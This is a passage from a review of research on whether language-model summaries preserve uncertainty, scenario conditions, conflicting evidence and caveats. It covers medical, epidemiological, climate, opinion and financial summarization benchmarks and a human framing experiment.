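Another problem was that the scoring ranked the distributions by a hypothetical sample size, a measure of how much evidence supports an estimate, rather than by how widely the estimates varied. For example, estimates around 5% with a sample size of 150 vary less than estimates around 45% with a sample size of 250, but under this scoring the second set had to sound more certain. When the researchers scored the same answers by variance, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54. Both scores were still well below the models' scores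 for likelihood, so the weakness is probably real but smaller than the main result suggests.

The researchers also tried stating the most likely probability and the sample size in the prompt, so that models didn't have to work them out. No model improved: GPT-5.4 performed exactly as before, and several small models did slightly worse. The only benefit was that scores varied less between contexts. The researchers conclude that models struggle to put known numbers into words, not to calculate them. But each prompt described only one distribution, so a model couldn't know that the sample sizes ran from 50 to 950 and had little basis for deciding whether a sample size of 150 meant "considerably uncertain" or "somewhat certain".

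The experiment differed from summarizing because models had to replace numbers with words from a fixed list, whereas a model summarizing a study can copy "4 to 14%". The results are relevant to summaries that replace numbers with words, and they give some reason to trust GPT-5.4's use of "likely" in those summaries. On average, its phrases for likelihood were only 8 percentage points from the midpoints of experts' definitions. For most of the other models, the difference was 24 to 41 points, and they tended to overstate how likely events were.

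### Projections that depend on a scenario

*EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing scenario conditions. It uses projections from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines results from several research teams projecting the same scenarios. The projections cover hospitalizations and deaths by age group and US state, with uncertainty ranges. Experts write a national summary of each round of projections, and these summaries served as the reference. The AI models summarized tables of projections rather than a finished paper, so the task differs somewhat from most in the earlier experiments.

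The round for 2025–26 had five scenarios:

| Who the vaccine is recommended for | No campaign | Campaign from mid-August | Campaign from late June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | | |
| High-risk groups | | B | C |
| Everyone eligible | | D | E |

Datta and colleagues' EpiNarrate system lets a summary compare two vaccination scenarios only if they differ in exactly one respect. It can compare scenarios B and C, which differ only in timing, or B and D, which differ only in who gets the vaccine. B and E differ in both, so nobody could tell which change caused the difference in results. The system can also compare A with a group of scenarios that share a feature, such as B and C, or compare two groups that are otherwise balanced, such as B and C with D and E.

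The system calculates the percentage change for each valid comparison. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, then writes a summary from the results. Before each bullet point, it has to list the comparisons and numbers it is using.

The accuracy score is the share of a summary's numerical claims that an LLM could verify. The coverage score is the share of the experts' findings that the summary includes, with half credit for a partial match. The table compares EpiNarrate with GPT-5.5, which wrote a summary directly from some of the data and descriptions of the scenarios.

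| Round | GPT-5.5, accuracy | GPT-5.5, coverage | EpiNarrate, accuracy | EpiNarrate, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% of 15 claims | 0.28 | 100% of 26 claims | 0.62 |
| 18 | 88% of 28 claims | 0.40 | 89% of 34 claims | 0.44 |
| 19 | 100% of 13 claims | 0.35 | 100% of 30 claims | 0.78 |

In round 19, all 13 of GPT-5.5's numerical claims were correct, but its summary covered only about a third of what the experts had reported. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate, with 75% of 23 claims correct in round 17 and 60% of 32 in round 18. In round 19, its summary wrongly described the data as a study of influenza.

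Other methods lost the scenario altogether. In one, a model planned which facts to include and then wrote them up, but the writing step sometimes dropped the scenario and produced statements such as "the model projects 1,707 deaths". The number may be correct for one scenario, but neither a reader nor the verifier can tell which. Another method gave the model only a statistical profile of each column in the data. The model could then report the highest value in the whole table, about the most alarming figure available, as if it were an ordinary projection.

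A range in a summary can look correct but omit a result in the opposite direction. One generated summary stated that a vaccination strategy reduced deaths "by 6.6% to 8.4%", but the three underlying results were reductions of 6.6% and 8.4% and an increase of 0.4%. The summary therefore presented a mixed result as a clear benefit. The verifier caught this error.

### What the accuracy score missed

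The verifier appears to have missed an error in EpiNarrate's summary of round 19, which received a perfect accuracy score. According to that summary, starting the campaign early reduces deaths by 2.0 to 2.6%, and extending vaccination from high-risk groups to everyone eligible reduces them by 2.2 to 2.8%. Doing both should therefore reduce deaths by roughly 4 to 5%. But the same summary gives a 2.6% *increase* in deaths for moving from the late campaign for high-risk groups to the early campaign for everyone. That figure probably belongs to the change from vaccinating everyone eligible to vaccinating only high-risk groups. This is another correct number in the wrong context, which a verifier can easily miss if it mainly checks whether each number appears in the data.

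Most readers would probably mistake the summary's ranges for the uncertainty in the projections. "2.2 to 2.8%" actually combines two comparisons, one for each start date, and each uses only the median projections. EpiNarrate drops the uncertainty ranges before the language model writes the summary, so the summary can't report them. This omission didn't lower the system's coverage score of 0.78, because the scoring left out the experts' caveats. The score is therefore evidence that the system reports many of the expected comparisons between scenarios, but not that it preserves uncertainty.

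Other features of the test probably favored EpiNarrate. GPT-5.5 was given only a random sample of the table, limited to the median and the two ends of the 95% range, so some of the findings it missed may not have been in its data. EpiNarrate had access to all the data and a description of the style of earlier expert reports. The verifier could check EpiNarrate's numbers against the working EpiNarrate had written, which made a perfect score easier to get. The verifier could also reject a correct number if it failed to follow the arithmetic. The size of EpiNarrate's advantage is quite uncertain because there were only three rounds, and coverage was almost equal in one of them.

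Datta and colleagues also ran a test that partly avoids the problem of unequal data. They removed the part of EpiNarrate that organizes the scenarios and kept the rest of the system. In round 19, coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.28, although the numerical claims were still correct. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in choosing the right comparisons. When the researchers instead stopped requiring the model to show its working, only 70% of its 46 numerical claims were correct.

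### Keeping the condition

EpiNarrate's scores don't show how often a model drops a scenario condition. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to this for context compression, in which one model shortens a long text so that another can answer a question from it with less computation. Unlike an ordinary summarizer, the compressing model sees the question in advance.

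The relevant part of the benchmark has 1,364 cases. Each contains a fact that holds only under a stated condition and a passage explaining that it doesn't hold otherwise. The names are invented, so a model can't fill the gaps from memory. One question is how many wildlife species live where a plant called thornvine grows. The text gives 45,000, but only according to one investigator's survey in the previous century, and other surveys found different numbers. A compressed text fails if it gives 45,000 without mentioning the survey.

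The source texts averaged about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), and most of the general-purpose models cut them to roughly 80 to 140 tokens. The table gives results for some of these models, in percent. The last column shows how often a model kept the condition and every other fact needed to answer the question.

| Model | Condition kept | All needed facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.2 | 71.2 |
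| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 65.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.1 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 0.1 |

Even the best model dropped the condition in about 15% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini dropped it in half. The prompts included worked examples and an instruction to keep necessary qualifiers, so an ordinary request to summarize could produce worse results. However, the test included no frontier-sized proprietary models, and the large differences within the Gemma family suggest that bigger models may do considerably better.

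Some of the loss comes from the length limit. Across the whole benchmark, the three strongest models kept all the needed facts an average of 33 percentage points more often when they had four times as many sentences. The weakest three gained only about 4 points, so extra space helps mainly if a model can already identify the needed facts.

The benchmark counts a condition as lost even when the compressed text leaves out both the 45,000 and the survey, although such a text isn't misleading. Man and colleagues don't separate this from the more harmful case in which the text keeps the number but drops the survey, so the figures don't show how often models turn conditional facts into unconditional ones. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 93% of 300 decisions, so its errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between models.

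Conditions can also disappear when an AI assistant saves notes about earlier conversations. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that keep such notes in *MemFail*. In one example, the original text stated that a character called Thorne builds clockwork machines "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". The notes recorded that Thorne builds the machines and tracks motivation on a chart, but left out the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at a motivation of 5, the assistant replied "Probably not" but suggested that he might do some related work.

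In the harder version of this test, the text spread each rule over three separate sentences. All four systems altered rules or removed important details, and giving them a stronger language model generally didn't help. The researchers designed the cases to provoke such failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use. But a scientific paper can also require a summarizer to connect separate passages, because it may describe its scenarios in the methods section and give the projected numbers several pages later.

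### Confidence labels in climate reports

Climate assessments would be good material for testing summaries because they use standard language for uncertainty. Many statements in IPCC reports end with a label such as "medium confidence", which reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. This label is separate from a projection's range and the scenario it assumes, so a summary can keep one of the three and omit the others.

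Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models could guess the confidence labels on statements from IPCC reports. They took 300 statements from a set of 8,094, removed the labels, and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people who weren't climate experts and 25% for random guessing. With access to web search, it was right 89.3% of the time. The IPCC reports are public, so its searches may have found the original sentences with their labels.

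Most models overestimated the statements' confidence levels on average, especially when the correct level was low or medium. This is only weak evidence of a general bias toward certainty, because any error on a "low" statement has to be an overestimate. On a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), the average error was 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Llama 3 70B.

Preserving a label is a different skill from guessing one, because a model that summarizes an IPCC report can copy the label from the text. No published test seems to measure how often summaries keep these labels. Lacombe and colleagues mention a 2023 framework by Bulian and colleagues in which people rated whether models conveyed uncertainty appropriately, but those models were answering questions about climate, not summarizing a text.

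A model's own beliefs may affect how it reports someone else's confidence. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested whether models could translate a speaker's words into a probability without being influenced by their own view of the claim, and found that the models' prior knowledge did influence their answers. The paper illustrates the risk with a statement that scientists think it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change, and the headline "Scientists Conclude Human Activities as Primary Driver of Climate Change". The headline's claim about climate change is true, but it conveys more certainty than those scientists expressed.

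## Evidence that points in two directions

Evidence can conflict in three ways. A single study can have offsetting results, such as a benefit and a side effect, and both may be well established. A faithful summary has to report both. Separate studies of the same question can disagree, in which case the summary has to mention the disagreement. Even when researchers pool all the studies, the combined result may be too uncertain to favor either treatment, and the summary then has to say that it doesn't settle the question.

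A single range can also hide disagreement between studies. One trial of a cholera vaccine found 76% fewer cases over two years (95% confidence interval 70 to 81%), while another found 45% fewer (26 to 59%). A systematic review, which gathers and weighs the studies on a question, pooled these results into an estimate of 64% fewer cases (19 to 84%). The pooled interval is wider than either trial's because the trials disagree. A summary that gives only "64%" hides that disagreement and reports a figure outside both trials' intervals.

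### Reaching the same conclusion as a review

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark built from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit known for careful medical reviews. For each of 284 questions, a model reads the studies behind one of a review's findings and chooses one of five answers about how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" (the studies didn't provide enough data to analyze) or "uncertain effect" (the reviewers analyzed the data but couldn't draw a conclusion). MedEvidence therefore tests how models handle disagreeing studies and uncertain pooled results, but not offsetting results, because each question covers one outcome.

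The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4%. Both models are now old. Disagreement between studies can't fully explain the wrong answers, because no model reached 60% on questions with only one study.

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower". They did slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". One question was about a school trial comparing daily COVID-19 tests for contacts of infected people with ten days of isolation. The reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a ratio of 0.96 for infections with symptoms. The interval ran from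 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more.

But the answer key sometimes contains a similar mistake. Polzak and colleagues coded a review's "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a non-significant result may just mean there was too little data. In another question that all 24 models got wrong, two studies had conflicting results on whether drains prevent fluid-filled cysts after surgery. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the key listed "no difference" because the pooled result wasn't significant. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible.

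The key also treats "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as the same answer, so it can't show whether a model keeps a hedge. Polzak and colleagues discarded findings where the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it. Those findings might have been among the hardest to summarize.

Accuracy rose with the reviewers' rating of the certainty of the evidence and with agreement among the studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models don't discount weak studies the way experts do. However, they measured agreement by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from each study alone. When a question has only one study, this is nearly the same as measuring whether DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, so part of the gap comes from the method.

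They also tried a more expert prompt that cast the model as the author of a Cochrane review. The model first summarized each study's design, population and level of evidence, then answered from those summaries. This helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Models still did worse on less certain evidence. One possible reason is that the final step relied on the summaries, so it couldn't use any detail the first step had left out.

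### Results from newer models

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 203 MedEvidence questions. They kept only questions with a definite answer and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with a made-up word, another medical treatment, an ordinary object or a toxic substance. Models chose "uncertain" much less often when they had the studies than when they didn't, even if the supposed treatment was absurd. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the fake treatments than for the real ones. Reporting what such trials appear to show is faithful summarizing, but the results suggest that having studies in the prompt makes models less likely to express doubt, whatever the studies contain.

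Conflicting evidence lowers models' accuracy only slightly when a question has one right answer to pick. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), 34 models averaged 94.1% accuracy on clinical questions with clean evidence and 92.5% with conflicting evidence. Judging the quality of evidence seems harder. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2 to 6% on questions from systematic reviews, and that both were weaker at classifying the quality of evidence.

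*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four newer open-weight models on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models searched medical databases and, in the main test, could find and read the review itself. When a model had read the review, the task was close to summarizing it. Answers also had to report harms, so the test covers offsetting results as well as uncertain ones.

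An LLM judge checked whether the wording matched the reviewers' certainty, with a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low. The table shows how often each element was missing or wrong.

| Element of the answer | All runs, range across models | Answers that had read the review |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 3 to 7% | 0% |
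| Estimate with its confidence interval | 13 to 17% | 0% |
| Harms (or a second outcome) | 11 to 21% | 4% |
| Wording that matches the certainty | 19 to 33% | 21% |

In the second row, models that had read the review almost always reported the uncertainty interval. That is encouraging, but the prompt asked for both the interval and the harms. The result therefore shows that these models can keep both when told to. It doesn't show what they include in an ordinary summary.

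Models were weakest at matching their wording to the certainty of the evidence. They got it wrong in 48% of runs on low-certainty findings, 29% on moderate-certainty ones, 10% on high-certainty ones and 5% on very uncertain ones. The typical error was to label the evidence correctly as low-certainty and then state the effect as a fact. Of the 639 answers from models that had read the review, 114 (18%) worded the effect too strongly.

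The low error rate on very uncertain findings contrasts with MedEvidence, where "uncertain effect" was the hardest answer, probably because models in MedEvidence had to judge the uncertainty themselves, while here they could repeat the reviewers' judgment. When Gumus hid the reviews, most errors understated the certainty instead. Of 17 failed answers that an AI assistant examined, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review and 2 overclaimed, largely because the remaining sources didn't contain the reviewers' full case.

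Gumus tested no frontier model, and physicians had not yet checked the scoring rules or the judge. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that included frontier models and research agents. With the Cochrane reviews blocked, the best system scored 0.337 out of 1 for accuracy and coverage combined. This suggests that reaching a review's conclusion independently remains hard, but the score doesn't separate failures to convey uncertainty from other errors.

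### Collecting opinions before writing

Research on summarizing opinions, such as product reviews, ran into similar problems before today's language models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early systems copied representative sentences, which preserved what people had written but read badly. Systems that wrote new sentences produced more readable summaries but tended to blend varied opinions into one overall sentiment. Many also favored common opinions over rare ones. *REFER* (2025) tried to correct this by having a model work out how common each opinion was before summarizing. This helped larger models include minority opinions, but smaller ones often struggled with the counting.

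Aghaebe and colleagues do not leave the conclusions to the model that writes the summary. They tested their method on film reviews, in which critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films.

The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about aspects such as the plot, the script and the pacing.
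2. A program finds the set of opinions that conflicts least with those of all the critics.
3. A language model puts these opinions into sentences and combines them into a paragraph.

The opinion a summary reports depends heavily on how the program measures conflict. Suppose seven critics like a film's plot and three don't. If the program adds up the disagreements, "good plot" contradicts three critics and "bad plot" contradicts seven, so it chooses "good plot". If it instead minimizes the largest disagreement with any one critic, the two options tie, and the method averages ties into a mixed opinion. A split of 99 to one would also produce a tie. Someone still has to choose between these measures, though separating the decision from the writing makes that choice explicit.

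An LLM judge rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the summaries showed disagreement. The table compares the method with prompting the model to combine all the reviews itself.

| Model | Model combines the reviews | Program merges the opinions first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

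The Llama models improved a lot, the Qwen models hardly changed, and GPT-5 got worse. Even the Llama gains may be partly due to the first step, in which a much larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, read the source texts. The method therefore looks useful for small models, but there is little evidence that it helps strong ones show disagreement. It would also need changes for scientific evidence, because critics' opinions count equally, while a trial of 50,000 people should count for more than a trial of 50.

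### The first source gets the most weight

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, examines how models handle contradictory sources in a prompt. Its September 2026 benchmark has 5,781 cases, about half of which ask for a summary. The 1,010 most relevant cases contain opposing viewpoints on political and social questions, but not conflicting studies.

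The researchers estimated each source's influence by removing sources in different combinations and using a small language model to calculate how much less likely the finished summary became. They converted the results into an imbalance score from 0 (all sources had equal influence) to 100 (one source had all of it). With two sources, a score of 30 corresponds to a split of 65% to 35%. On opposing viewpoints, the seven models scored between 29.8 (GPT-5) and 36.9 (Llama 3.1 8B). The measure agreed only moderately with human ratings, about as well as two people agreed with each other.

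A summary could be lopsided even if the sources supported nearly all of its claims. For GPT-OSS-20B, the sources supported 92.5% of the claims in summaries of opposing viewpoints, but the imbalance score was 34.5.

The first source usually had the most influence on the summary. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of opposing viewpoints, it accounted for 35% of the total influence, compared with an equal share of roughly 22%. In summaries about different people or things with the same name, it accounted for 69%, about twice an equal share. The first source dominated in all seven models, and shuffling the sources only moved the advantage to whichever one came first. If the same holds for scientific papers, the order in which someone uploads them could affect which finding a summary emphasizes.

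Yang and colleagues reduced the imbalance by changing the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity as a model read the sources both separately and together, then shifted the activity toward the average of the separate readings. Llama's score on opposing viewpoints fell from 36.9 to 27.7, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell only from 34.5 to 32.0. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

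Models' internal activity may reflect more conflict between sources than their summaries report. A simple classifier could usually detect from this activity whether a model's sources conflicted. However, the researchers created the versions without conflict by removing sources, so the classifier may have partly detected that the text was shorter. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine, where the strength of evidence could be recovered from models' internal activity but not from the grades they stated.

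### Alarm, reassurance or the majority view?

None of this work shows a general bias toward alarm. The closest evidence comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), in which 13 older models summarized 200 abstracts of clinical trials in 10 to 200 words. Only 26% of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts included the effects consistently. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A short summary might therefore mention a side effect without indicating how strong the evidence for it is. This could alarm readers, but the study didn't test how they reacted.

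The evidence for a tilt toward reassurance is also thin. Williams found a slight tendency to favor positive results in trial summaries. In Gumus's test, models missed harms more often than they missed the direction of the main effect, but most of that difference disappeared once the models had read the review. In MedEvidence, models often turned "uncertain" into "no difference", which is reassuring about a side effect but discouraging about a benefit. Of the 202 answers that Gumus's test classed as too strongly worded, 92 stated plainly that a treatment made little or no difference. These errors favor definite answers, whether or not the answers are reassuring.

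There is better evidence that summaries favor majority views, but it comes from summaries of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries of public comments represented minority opinions less well than others, for every model and topic tested. The gap was 34 times the gap for randomly chosen opinions. That ratio is large partly because the random gap was close to zero (0.0011, against 0.0364 for minority opinions), so the result shows a consistent bias more than a large one. The researchers identified minority opinions automatically by how much they differed from the rest, so some may have been unusually worded versions of common views.

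Other tilts don't follow the majority. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites earlier work in which small models favored left-of-center opinions when summarizing social media posts. In financial summaries, the tilt depends on the model. These differences and the advantage of the first source mean that readers can't correct a summary by assuming it always leans the same way.

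Following the majority of studies can also give the wrong answer. One MedEvidence question was whether antibiotics before breast cancer surgery prevent infections. Among the trials that DeepSeek V3 discussed individually, two found a significant reduction and three didn't, so the drugs would seem not to work if you just counted trials. But small trials often miss real effects, and the reviewers found fewer infections with antibiotics in their pooled analysis. Only 2 of the 24 models gave the right answer.

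### When equal space misleads

Sometimes a one-sided summary is better. Suppose 20 large, careful trials find that a drug saves lives and one small trial finds the opposite. A two-sentence summary that gave each side one sentence would mislead readers more than one that left out the small trial. A slightly longer summary could mention the small trial and explain why it barely changes the conclusion.

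Giving equal weight to unequal evidence is called false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to the journalistic ideal of presenting both sides, which works for matters of opinion but misleads when the facts clearly favor one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) points out that false balance benefits the fringe view, so it isn't neutral. Research on climate coverage, cited in *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers* (2024), has shown that it can also affect what people believe.

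This argument applies when studies disagree, but not when results offset each other, as when a drug has both a benefit and a side effect. Strong evidence for the benefit is no reason to leave out the side effect, because the side effect doesn't contradict the benefit. The argument also requires someone to have judged the quality of the evidence, which models did badly in MedEvidence.

Some attempts to make summaries fairer could introduce false balance. The imbalance score used by Yang and colleagues treats all sources as equally valid. That may suit political opinions, but if the 20 careful trials were combined in one document and the small one were in another, the score would penalize a summary for giving the 20 more weight. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tested a prompt that instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, and to describe a disagreement if the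 question is genuinely contested. The second instruction is a useful safeguard, but comparing only the strongest evidence leaves out how much evidence each side has. If each side has one excellent trial, they look equal even if one side has 19 more.

Models don't seem especially prone to false balance without such instructions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on settled science and found almost no false balance, even when the user expressed skepticism. Llama asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often when the user was skeptical. The models were answering questions, so the results could differ for summaries of a set of documents, particularly if the documents give both sides equal space.

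## Do readers decide differently after a summary?

A lost caveat does most harm when someone acts on the summary. The most direct test comes from finance, though it used language models as investors. Lee and colleagues shortened company disclosures, had two models make an investment judgment from each short version, and compared those judgments with the ones the same models made from the full text.

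### Company reports in 20 bullet points

The disclosures came from the S&P 100, a group of 100 large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They consisted of 300 quarterly filings, cut to the section where managers discuss results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors. In the main test, GPT-5.4 mini reduced each text to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

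Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as investors. Using only the text in the prompt, they gave the probability that the company's stock would lose more than 5% in the next quarter ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull") or end up in between ("neutral"). The researchers averaged three runs for each text.

The researchers measured the effect of a summary in two ways. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the most probable outcome changes. The total variation distance measures how far the probabilities move, whether or not the most probable outcome changes. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities, because probability that leaves one outcome goes to another and would otherwise be counted twice. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

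The table works through four invented filings. Each set of numbers gives the probabilities of bear, neutral and bull.

| Filing | From the full text | From the summary | Distance | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25 | Yes, bull to bear |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20 | No |
| C | 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 | (0 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.02 | Yes, neutral to bull |
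| D | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0 | No |

Two of the four judgments flip, a flip rate of 50%, and the average distance is about 0.12. Both measures are needed because the judgment on filing C flips although the probabilities hardly move, while the summary of filing B makes the investor much more confident without flipping the judgment.

In the real filings, the summaries flipped 31.5% of the judgments. Some of these flips were not caused by summarizing, because a model doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way. When the models received the full filing a second time, 7.0% of the judgments flipped. The average distance was 0.153 with the summaries and 0.050 on rereading. The effect was slightly smaller for earnings calls, where summaries flipped 24.9% of judgments and rereading flipped 5.7%.

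Longer summaries didn't solve the problem. When the researchers varied the length from 5 to 40 bullet points on a subset of 150 documents, the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading at every length. Summaries from each of the four models tested also flipped more than twice as many judgments as rereading did. Some models' summaries pushed the investors toward bear and others toward bull, and summaries by two different models led to the same judgment only about 75% of the time. An investor who always used the same model could therefore be swayed toward bear or bull without knowing it.

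### Headlines without their caveats

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a language model split each disclosure into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts, such as a caveat, an offsetting loss or a comparison with last year, change how to read a headline, and the rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries.

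The researchers then added missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped a judgment. Restoring the context facts brought back the original judgment in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts did so in 16 to 19%, which is how often flips reverse just because the model gets a longer text and another try. Context therefore accounted for roughly 20 percentage points. For earnings calls, which had lost less context to begin with, the gap was smaller, at 33% against 19 to 27%.

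This is good evidence that missing context causes some of the flips, but 63% of the flipped judgments about filings stayed flipped after the context was restored. The labeling also somewhat favored finding an effect of context, because the prompt defined context partly by whether the investor model would read a headline differently without it.

The summarizing prompt may also have contributed to the loss. It required exactly one fact per bullet point. Under that rule, "revenue rose 12%, mostly because of a one-time sale" takes up two of the 20 bullet points, and the one-time sale looks like a minor detail on its own. A summary requested as an ordinary paragraph might keep more caveats, so the 31.5% figure is probably not a good estimate of what happens when someone pastes a filing into a chatbot.

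### A better prompt and an auditing agent

The first remedy was a prompt instructing the summarizer to give each number with the comparison that makes it meaningful, and to include caveats and offsetting evidence when they would materially change the interpretation. The prompt also ruled out including positive and negative facts mechanically, or forcing a neutral tone on a filing with a clear direction.

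The second remedy added an auditing agent, a model that can search the source. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote a draft with the context prompt. The agent looked up passages the drafts disagreed on, made at least four such checks, and picked the draft that overclaimed less. It couldn't edit the drafts, because in early trials its edits tended to break the context the drafts had preserved.

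On a Lockheed Martin earnings call, for example, managers said they couldn't yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defense system. They also warned that they couldn't rule out further problems in older programs. The agent picked a draft that kept both qualifications over one that listed Golden Dome as part of "the main new upside" and left out the warning. With Gemini as the investor, the full transcript and the chosen draft both led to "neutral", while the rejected draft led to "bull".

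| Text given to the investor models | Flip rate, filings | Flip rate, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary, plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries by two models, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary, context prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Draft chosen by the auditing agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

For filings, most of the improvement came from the context prompt. The agent's further improvement over the context prompt was not statistically significant for either kind of document. For earnings calls, the context prompt's improvement over the plain prompt was not significant either. A second test, with five possible outcomes instead of three, gave no clearer result. The context prompt did better than the agent on filings (18.7% against 21.3%), but on earnings calls the context prompt did no better than the plain prompt (30.7% for both).

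The context prompt also stated that a model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from the bullet points, and it included an instruction to preserve the direction of that judgment. Some of the improvement may come from knowing in advance what decision the summary would be used for, which most summarizers don't know. Someone who summarizes a medical trial for the public, for example, doesn't know whether a reader wants to choose a treatment, write a news story or set a budget.

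Lee and colleagues also tested the agent in a commercial forecasting product, because a judgment can match the source and still be poor. They measured the correlation between the rankings of predicted and actual stock returns. With the agent's summaries, this correlation was 8.3% higher than with the full disclosures and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries. These figures imply that the correlation was about 13% lower with plain summaries than with the full text. The test compares forecasts with real outcomes, but it covers only three quarters, and the paper gives no uncertainty range for these figures.

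The main limitation is that no human made any of these decisions. A human analyst might notice that a profit figure lacks a comparison and open the filing to find it, which the investor models couldn't do. But an analyst in a hurry might rely on the summary as heavily as the models did.

### What people do with a summary

The best-known human experiment, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), is about shopping. It studied framing, where wording can change a decision even though the facts are the same. The models tested, all small or old by now, summarized product reviews and news interviews, and another model classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

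The researchers then asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. People who read an AI summary said yes 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%.

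However, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Such changes are rare: in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only 1.4 to 2.2% of four models' summaries of product reviews went from negative to positive. Across all changes, three of the models made reviews more favorable about as often as less favorable, and the fourth made them less favorable more than twice as often as more favorable.

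The experiment therefore shows that a summary with the wrong message can change what people say they would buy. It doesn't show that AI summaries in general make people buy more, and the models' usual errors might reduce sales slightly. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

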